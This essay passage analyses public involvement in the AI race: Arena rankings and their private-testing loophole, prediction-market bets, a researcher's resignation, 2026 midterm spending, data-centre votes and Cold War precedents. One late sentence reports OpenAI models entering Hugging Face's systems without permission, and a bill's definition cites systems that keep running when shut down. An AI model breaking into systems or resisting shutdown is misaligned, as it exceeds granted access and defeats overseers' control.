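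Arena hides the models' names from voters, which stops them from choosing a model because they like the brand. But voters see only two answers, so they cannot tell whether a model would deceive its developer or break into someone's computer. Arena's users influence the race between firms because companies want to rank first, but they reward pleasing answers rather than careful testing.

Companies can also improve their scores without building a much better model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena let a small group of favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most. In a simulation, a company that tried 10 versions raised its best score by about 100 points. By the formula above, a lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of comparisons.

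Part of that gain is luck, because if a company enters 10 identical models, some will happen to get kinder voters, and the company can keep the highest score. The researchers also submitted several versions of their own to the real Arena and found that even identical or nearly identical models could gain this way. The 100 points come from the simulation, so they don't measure how much Google's or Meta's actual scores are inflated. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* also describes the risk that developers will fit their models to the topics and formats popular on the site.

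In September 2025, Arena began selling AI companies analyses of how their models perform, so its customers are now the companies it ranks. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* estimates that by June 2026 Arena's revenue had reached a rate of $100 million a year, while its five million voters worked for free. Arena has a strong reason to stay honest, because a ranking that people distrust is worth little, but it also has a reason to keep its customers happy. Publishing the result of every private test would be a good way to reassure voters.

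### Betting on first place

Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if something happens. A price of 97 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 97 percent. Both markets let people bet on which AI model is "best" and use Arena's text ranking to settle the bets.

Each Kalshi contract names a model and, under the terms in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, pays if that model ranks first at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on a set date. If two models tie for first, the one with the higher score wins, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. Polymarket's contracts name a company instead and settle at noon. In December 2026, its rules break ties between models by score, then alphabetically by company name. A year earlier, the rules ranked companies by score from the start, according to Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of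 November*. In an exact tie, Google would have beaten xAI because its name comes first alphabetically.

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) took trading volumes from the two markets' own data feeds. These are the figures for some of the monthly contracts:

| Month | Winner on Polymarket | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Google | $36.3 million | $471,000 |
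| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5 million | $3.2 million |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3 million | $56,000 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | $8.2 million | $1.7 million |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | $3.3 million | $155,000 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | $4.2 million | $254,000 |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | $97,000 |

In July, September and October, none of the models listed on Kalshi won, because an unlisted model was on top when Kalshi checked. Someone who knew which model would win could not have bet on it there, only against the listed ones.

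These sums are a poor measure of how many people are watching, because the same money can change hands many times and a few people can trade a lot. Only 1,302 traders produced the $514,000 that Polymarket recorded on whether xAI would be first in November 2025. Some of the trading is also hard to explain as forecasting. Of the $29 million traded on the January 2026 contest, $7.5 million was on Meituan, the Chinese food-delivery company, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model at the end of January*. Traders may have been betting against it to collect a tiny but almost certain profit.

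A bet gives a bystander a reason to care who wins. In the terms of the 2013 race model, someone who bets $100 on Google develops a little enmity towards Anthropic. But the contract pays the same whether Google's model is safe or dangerous, so it gives the bettor no new reason to care about precautions.

### The race in the news

DeFi Rate's headline describes Google as leading "the race", and similar headlines are easy to find. Research on how common such coverage is, or how it affects readers, is much harder to find. A study of British newspapers and broadcasters in 2018, by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute, looked at a closely related question. It found that nearly 60 percent of the articles on AI were about companies' products, announcements or other initiatives. That suggests companies had a lot of influence over what counted as AI news, but an article about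 a new product doesn't necessarily present it as a move in a race.

Researchers know more about horse-race journalism, which covers elections by reporting who is ahead and what tactics the candidates are using. In experiments described in their 1997 book *Spiral of Cynicism*, Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson found that news about campaign strategy made people more cynical about politics than news about issues did. Yet when Shanto Iyengar and colleagues gave American voters a CD of campaign coverage in 2000, the voters were drawn to the horse-race stories.

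Like election coverage that focuses on who is winning, coverage of AI as a race might attract readers while making them suspect that every safety promise is a tactic. But this is only an analogy. An election is a contest whose spectators choose the winner, while people disagree about whether countries are in an AI race at all. A direct test would randomly assign readers to see the same news about a new model with or without talk of who is ahead, then ask them about safety rules.

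### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reported that his post had nearly 76 million views within hours, and the total later passed 170 million. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read Coxon's post may be far lower than 170 million.

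Coxon's warning was not new, so something other than novelty must explain its reach. Coxon credited the cyberattacks of the previous months. Lichtenberg points to anger over data centres, which most Americans had come to oppose by March 2026. He also suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence for or against the danger. A single post is also not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

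Critics suspected a publicity campaign. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) relayed a report that a communications firm with clients in the AI-safety movement had tried by email to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September. The same day, he told Fox News that he had not worked with any third parties. If the report is right, that answer was at best misleading. But the email was sent the day after the post, which already had tens of millions of views, so it does not explain the initial surge. AI companies also employ publicists, and Schattschneider would have expected the weaker side to seek help finding an audience.

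The clearest measured effect was on how much voters cared about AI. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters. After Coxon's resignation, the firm's head, David Shor, reported that AI's importance had risen as much in a week as in the whole previous year, and ranked it 22nd, about level with crime. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes both findings. AI was already climbing before September, so the resignation cannot account for the entire seven-place rise.

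Even then, most voters cared more about other things. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 2026), 44 percent called AI very important to their vote, ranking it 11th of 16 issues. The economy was first, with 84 percent.

The polls do not show that Coxon also frightened people, because they measured different beliefs. Shor found that 64 percent of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, whereas a poll from early summer found that 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely. The earlier poll, in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, suggests that fear of AI does not by itself make it a political priority. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, so most of those who thought extinction likely ranked at least two other issues above it.

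A surge of interest in the dangers of the AI race did not bring a comparable surge of betting on it. Polymarket's volume on the best model rose by about $1 million between August and September, but was still less than a fifth of June's. One reason may be that Anthropic had won every month since February, which left little suspense.

### From watching to acting

Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders cited the resignation in support of a pause. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had long struggled to get lawmakers' attention, went to meet one member of Congress, and about six came through with questions. Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his call for a slowdown.

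Much of this was already under way. Cruz and Sanders had both been working on AI bills, and Anthropic had proposed a collective slowdown in June. Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for a bill he already supported. Coxon probably made it easier for people to push for what they already wanted. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* called it unlikely that Congress would pass any AI law before the new year, partly because the House had just begun a seven-week recess.

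There is little direct evidence on whether following the AI race makes people more politically active or gives them a substitute for political activity. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, recording what they read, whether they bet, and whether they later wrote to a politician or joined a group. View counts don't provide this information. One online petition to Congress, which quoted Coxon and mentioned his post's 70 million views, had 233 signatures when Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!* recorded it. Other people may have signed other petitions, phoned their representatives or gone to a protest, so the comparison only illustrates how few viewers any one campaign may reach.

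Campaigners saw an opportunity. Maxime Fournes, who heads the protest group PauseAI, told supporters in *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* to spend the next few days only on contacting journalists and policymakers, protesting and speaking out. Eleven weeks after the resignation, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still thought that too few people were acting and that grassroots groups had far too little money. Gates founded one such group and was appealing for funds, but a campaigner would also have had good reason to say so if millions of viewers had become volunteers.

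Pressure seems to have affected at least one competitor. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that he had no plans to give more to a super PAC that opposes strong AI rules, because it had become a distraction inside the company. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026) reported that progressive politicians had been campaigning against the group for some time, so the pressure came from organised opponents as well as a watching public.

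All this attention produced little organised action, which would not have surprised Schattschneider. He compared a public acting on its own to a locomotive without rails. He thought people could use their power only when rival parties offered them a real choice, and many Americans trust neither party on AI.

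## Elections, ballot measures and lobbying in the United States

In November 2026, Americans elected a new Congress and, in 41 local contests, voted on data centres. They did not vote on how fast AI should develop, but the new lawmakers will help decide who may regulate it. Congress, the White House and the states had been fighting over that question for more than a year.

### The fight over state laws

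Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so the states have written their own. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. Many companies would rather follow one federal law that overrides, or preempts, the states' laws.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI before writing any federal rules to replace state laws. They put a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). By November, Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

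Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right, but a state may still change a law to avoid a lawsuit or keep a grant. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto.

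In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made narrower proposals. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. It would stop states from adding requirements that those developers disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents.

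On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a floor instead of a ceiling, replacing weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A federal floor would give the industry little of what it wanted, because companies would still have to follow any stricter state law. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA assumes would come from people adopting AI faster.

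Washington may also be less friendly to the companies than they had hoped. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate.

### Two networks, one industry

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI-related election money in 2026. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. Public First started a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it.

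Public First wants stricter rules but also depends on AI money. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the gift on elections. Such a gift can still help a campaign indirectly if it frees other money for election spending.

NDTV Profit gave these figures for the two networks shortly after the election:

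| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

Two of the races where Leading the Future backed a candidate were still undecided at that point. One was the Mississippi Senate race, where the group's candidate, Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith, later lost.

The two totals add up to about $117 million, while a tracker run by the writer Molly White recorded $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the gap is spending on state offices, such as more than $2 million by Leading the Future in the Florida governor's race. The networks' totals probably also include costs not tied to any one candidate.

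Both networks promote AI, and each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive were paying for opposite sides of an argument about regulation while their companies raced each other. People who wanted both companies to slow down had fewer wealthy backers. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with union backing that launched in June, spent $612,000 opposing one Republican in North Carolina, much less than the networks spent on the contests they favoured.

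### Alex Bores and Darline Graham

The most expensive of those contests was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI disclosure law. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

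The losing side spent almost twice as much as the winning side, which weakens the common account that the AI industry bought the defeat. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated the author of an AI law without electing an opponent of such laws. Its spending may have made more sense as a warning to state legislators that writing an AI bill could lead to $8 million being spent against them in their next primary. Sledge traces the method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily against candidates who favoured strict rules for its industry.

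Leading the Future's campaign, which may have been meant as a warning, also frightened some of its own donors. Brockman had already given the super PAC $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he backed out after the primary because so many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from it in October.

In South Carolina, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in the final weeks supporting Darline Graham, a Republican defending a Senate seat in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Brad Carson, the head of Public First, as concluding that "being pro-data center can't help you."

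I doubt that one race can show this. Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Mississippi, so most of the swing in South Carolina probably came from the same national causes. Andrews also ran on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. Nobody knows how Graham would have done without the $4.8 million.

### How to win 41 races without changing any

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of their races and Public First's won 59 percent. That difference is weak evidence of which network had more influence, because a group can choose candidates who would win anyway.

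Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning, and eight who each have a 30 percent chance. It can expect about 39 winners from the first group and between two and three from the second, or roughly 41 out of 48, even if its money has no effect on anyone's vote. (These odds are invented, but the result matches Leading the Future's.)

The network put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge analyzed official filings and found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Such donations may still give donors access to politicians who didn't need the money to win.

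In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) looked instead at competitive races. Crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first 12 to be decided, and had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race, which the Democrat Sherrod Brown won. The AI networks mostly stayed out of competitive races, so they had less money at stake.

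Political groups' success can also look different when measured by money instead of races. White's tracker, in *Election results*, covers the primaries for 88 seats in which crypto and AI groups had spent money. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but 28 percent of their money went to the losing side, because a few of the races they lost were expensive.

Even a victory in a close race may not change policy. Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship with Leading the Future's help, endorsed the kind of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Public First could point to clearer results. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, are both entering Congress with its support, although they already favoured regulation before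 anyone spent money on them.

### Forty votes against data centres

In the local votes on data centres, people decided on a policy directly rather than choosing between parties. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, reports a count by Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections.

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
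|---|---|---|
| Ban data centres completely | 5 | Passed |
| Ban them with exceptions, or ban only large ones | 12 | Passed |
| Halt development for six months | 3 | Passed |
| Require voters' approval for certain developments | 2 | Passed |
| Introduce zoning rules | 2 | Passed |
| Require financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | 1 | Passed |
| Express opposition, with no legal force | 2 | Passed |
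| Express support, with no legal force | 7 | Failed |
| Allow data centres on particular land | 5 | Failed |
| Uphold terms for talks with a data-centre company | 1 | Failed |
| Require a review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

Voters passed 27 restrictive measures and rejected 13 that favoured development. Several accounts incorrectly combine these figures and report that voters passed 40 restrictions. Nine of the 40 results have no legal force.

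Other totals differ partly because outlets counted at different times or counted different things. On election night, the news service Stateline used another tracker, which showed 33 restrictive measures passed or leading and about a dozen still uncounted, according to The Free Press Journal. Semafor, which Merchant (2026) quotes in *A generative election*, counted more than 30 localities in nine states. It counted places rather than measures, and one town, Wilmington in Ohio, voted on four measures. Ballotpedia's measures were spread over 10 states, but the restriction in North Dakota failed, which leaves nine. Reason reported the day after the vote that opponents of data centres had lost two contests instead of one. NDTV Profit's figure of 43 cities is harder to reconcile with the others, because some measures covered counties and some towns had several.

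In the national exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. That majority is large enough to explain why opponents won 40 of 41 local votes. The poll is a better guide to national opinion than the local win rate, because a side with 60 percent support in every town would win every vote. Towns also tend to hold these votes where somebody has proposed a data centre or neighbours have organised against one.

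The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and that they varied widely. Both points are fair, but the institute wrongly describes all 21 as restrictions that passed. Fifteen were, and the other six were pro-development measures that failed. Still, the pattern was the same from Maine to Kansas. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

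### 56 percent or 1 percent

Accounts differ on whether AI also influenced the votes for Congress. In an exit poll that NBC reported, 23 percent of voters called AI data centres "crucial" to their vote and another 33 percent called them a major factor. A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what had driven people's votes.

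CNN and CBS News also published results showing widespread opposition to data centres, but these came from the same survey as NBC's, so they are not extra evidence for the 56 percent figure. The research firm SSRS ran the survey for the Associated Press and six broadcasters, including NBC, CNN and CBS, as the Associated Press's *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* explains. SSRS planned to interview about 75,000 voters before election day and another 25,000 at polling places.

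The 56 percent and 1 percent figures can both be right because the pollsters asked different questions. Suppose a voter rates the importance of the cost of living at 9 out of 10, corruption at 8 and AI at 7. She may well call AI a major factor when asked to rate it, but she will name the cost of living when asked for the one thing that drove her vote. If every voter answered this way, 100 percent would call AI a major factor and none would name it as their main reason.

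Rating questions also remind people of an issue they might not have mentioned themselves. CBS News (2026) reports that roughly nine in 10 voters in the same exit poll called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. Compared with those figures, 56 percent looks substantial but not enormous.

The exit poll asked voters to pick a single top issue from only six options, which Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* lists as the economy, democracy, crime, foreign policy, health care and immigration, so the question cannot confirm or contradict Cygnal's result. An NBC poll in October included data centres as an option, and 3 percent of voters chose them.

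Among people who voted for a Democrat for the House, 62 percent called corruption crucial and 59 percent the cost of living. Fewer than 30 percent called AI data centres crucial, about the same share as for immigration enforcement (28 percent), one of the most heavily covered subjects in American politics.

Neither kind of question measures how many votes AI changed. A voter may name AI as their main reason but vote for the same party as always, or rank it third but switch parties because of it. Even a small shift can matter, because if 1 percent of voters move from one party to the other, the gap between the parties changes by two points.

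TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that in an August survey of 1,000 Americans, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But Trump had loudly defended data centres, so some people may have turned against them because they disliked him. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby, yet they mostly voted Republican.

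Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. *Reason* suggests that when candidates of both parties oppose data centres, nobody gains much by attacking them. That may be right, but campaigns also choose different messages for difficult seats, so a simple comparison of winners and losers is poor evidence that the message failed.

Adam Kovacevich of the industry-friendly group Chamber of Progress dismissed talk of an AI election as "wish-casting" and called the result a referendum on Trump and his economy. He is probably right about the size of the Democratic victory, since Trump's 38 percent approval rating alone would have lost his party many seats. But respondents to a Cygnal survey had a clear view on AI, even though it mostly did not decide their vote. When asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, they put AI companies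 and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### What people were voting on

When the August survey let people explain their opposition to data centres in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 13 percent a general distrust of AI and its industry, and only 10 percent the cost of utilities. Reason, by contrast, thinks voters mainly feared higher electricity bills. In April, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, had also concluded that people worry more about what a data centre would do to life in their community than about electricity prices.

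Other motives are harder to separate. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works," which is a complaint about both the neighbourhood and jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who were afraid for the careers they were just starting. He thought voters were angry more about a world that was changing faster and slipping out of their control than about any specific thing.

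Distrust of wealth probably also contributed, because voting against a data centre was one of the few ways to vote against technology billionaires. Ninety-six percent of Democratic House voters said the economic system favours the wealthy, and technology billionaires were among the election's biggest spenders. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks together.

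Voters' views on the AI race itself are the hardest to infer from these results. All 41 local measures were about buildings, land, power or taxes. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, thought the "beat China" message had not succeeded "in places that it really needed to". That is one lobbyist's impression, and a voter could reject the slogan and still want America to lead. Residents who oppose a data centre near them may also still want the country to have plenty of them.

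However, the votes could affect the AI race even if nobody meant them to. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on building more. Developers might move to other states or abroad. Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, where American votes will not protect local water supplies.

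Ohio voters did not have the chance to vote for more careful testing of AI models. A shortage of computing power would slow companies down without making them more careful. A developer that waits six months for a data centre need not spend that time testing its models, and might test them less if it falls behind a rival.

### Changes under pressure

Politicians reacted to data centres well before election day. Governor Greg Abbott had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that an automatic system kept issuing some permits until the advocacy group Public Citizen noticed and the state shut it down. Hinojosa, who went on to beat Abbott in the election, called the halt a pause "in name only".

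In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro had also supported data centres. A July poll reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that 56 percent of voters approved of him but only 24 percent approved of his handling of data centres. In August he announced what he called the strictest guardrails in the nation, and he won another term. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds that his Republican opponent had attacked him as too favourable to technology firms.

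Mamo read both governors' reversals as signs of public resistance, though he had not seen their private polling. The link between pressure and outcome is clearer in Brockman's cancelled donation, but that pressure came mostly from his own employees. Staff have power that most bystanders lack, because OpenAI can replace a super PAC's advertisements more easily than it can replace its researchers.

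Trahan's rewritten bill is the change that matters most for AI developers. She had co-written a bill that would have limited state laws, but after the election she proposed to protect the stricter ones. Democrats no longer needed Republican votes to pass it through the House, so the rewrite may reflect what could pass more than a change in her views. A new cross-party group in the House, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, attracted more than two dozen members in November. It wants to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

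### What the new majority cannot do

Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. The Democrats will have 56, so they must persuade at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of each house. If every member votes, that takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump opposes slowing AI down, and days after the election he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas.

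Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reasoned the same way. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," he said, and advised anyone serious about regulation to build a broad coalition. His network can succeed without a majority if it has enough senators to block a bill or demand a weaker one.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most radical proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. Neither house has passed it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one, and includes the ability to speed up AI research, keep running when a person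 tries to shut the system down, and enter secured computer systems without permission, as OpenAI models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Less demanding proposals include the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Even these may take a while to pass. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) describes a debate on 1 December at which a Utah Republican legislator, the head of CCIA and Butler of EPIC all doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. House Democrats were meanwhile arguing over whether to create a special committee on AI, because some incoming committee leaders did not want to give up their own authority over AI.

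Congress has moved faster on electricity. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, tell the federal energy regulator to protect households from the costs of powering data centres. Members of both parties could support that without deciding whether AI companies should slow down.

The difficulty of passing federal laws helps AI companies keep racing, because Congress is less likely to limit the pace of development. But it can also hurt them, because states keep their AI laws unless Congress preempts them, and Democrats have just taken full control of six more state governments.

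## What publics did in earlier technological races

It is too early to know whether the elections of November 2026 will affect the AI race, but some earlier technological races are over, and historians have had decades to study and debate them. The American public had no part in the decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. It could follow the race to the Moon but disliked paying for it, and it voted heavily against the nuclear arms race. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, helped set the rules for a new kind of genetic research.

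### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be hundreds of times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to make that effort.

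The eight advisers who met that October all opposed an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, although they thought it would probably succeed within five years. According to the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), six of them wanted the United States to promise never to build one, whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that if the Soviets used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its many atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb. In the terms of RAND's model of an AI race, they thought coming second would do little harm.

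The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to make the pledge depend on the Soviet response. They wanted to invite other countries to join it, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke it.

The committee also recommended declassifying enough information to tell the public how destructive the bomb would be. Fermi and Rabi wanted the president to tell Americans and the world that starting such a programme was wrong. But none of the advisers proposed asking the public before the government decided.

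President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. The project was no longer a complete secret, because a senator had mentioned it on television the previous November. But voters could not read the strongest objections until 1974, when the advisers' report was declassified.

The physicist Herbert York, who had run a weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct. But six of them had wrongly doubted that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb within a decade. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first full American test. Soviet physicists had begun their work before Truman's decision, so American restraint might not have stopped them. Edward Teller, the bomb's best-known supporter, had told Fermi in 1945 that they could delay such a weapon by some years at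 most.

Nobody can tell whether an open debate would have changed Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. The Soviets had just tested an atomic bomb and the Communists had just won the civil war in China, so frightened voters might have demanded the weapon even more strongly than Edward Teller did.

### The race to the Moon

The government's plan to land people on the Moon and its likely cost were public from the start. In May 1961, the month President Kennedy proposed the landing, Gallup asked 3,449 Americans whether they wanted to spend an estimated $40 billion on it, or about $225 per person. The National Academies' *Pathways to Exploration* (2014) reprints the question. In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, Launius (2003) found that majorities opposed such spending in nearly every poll of the 1960s.

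Answers depended on whether pollsters asked about the goal or the bill:

| Date | What people had to judge | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Landing a man on the Moon | 43% | 46% |
| 1967 | Whether the space programme was worth $4 billion a year | 34% | 54% |
| July 1969 | Whether Apollo was worth its cost | 53% | Not reported |
| April 1970 | Whether the landing was worth $4 billion a year for nine years | 39% | 56% |

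The 1967 figures come from a Harris poll described in SpaceRef's *Space Travel in the 21st Century*, and The New Atlantis reports the 1970 result. The 1969 figure, from the month of the first landing, is the only one in which Launius found a majority calling Apollo worth the expense. Some of the apparent fall by 1970 may be due to the question's wording, which reminded people that they had been paying for nine years. In December 2003, Gallup found 53 percent support for a new Moon programme, but only 31 percent when the question mentioned "billions of dollars".

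Most Americans disliked the cost of Apollo, but their opposition did not stop it. Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and in November 1962 he told the head of NASA, "I am not that interested in space." Launius concludes that Apollo went ahead for Cold War reasons and that the public mostly went along with it.

Public opinion may still have helped to shorten the programme. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970. But by then the United States had won the race to the Moon, and the government also needed money for the Vietnam War and for tackling poverty at home, so it is hard to tell how much the polls mattered.

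Apollo later became popular. Since the 1980s, majorities have said it was worth the cost and effort, according to HuffPost. Supporters of faster AI development could argue that today's worried public will be grateful too. It may be, but people looking back on Apollo know that it worked, and they no longer have to choose between funding it and funding schools. The main danger also fell on astronauts who had volunteered, while other Americans risked their taxes. People who object to the AI race often fear for their lives or jobs.

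### The nuclear freeze

In 1979, the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg suggested that peace groups demand that both the United States and the Soviet Union stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons, instead of asking only the United States to stop. She predicted that most Americans would agree. The Fox, Change Research and Politico polls on AI left out a joint option like this.

Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favour of a nuclear freeze and 20 percent against. In June 1982, nearly a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn, people in 10 states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties voted on freeze measures, which passed in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. The votes covered about a third of the American electorate, a far larger share than the data-centre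 votes of 2026. They were only advisory, because a state could not sign a treaty with the Soviet Union.

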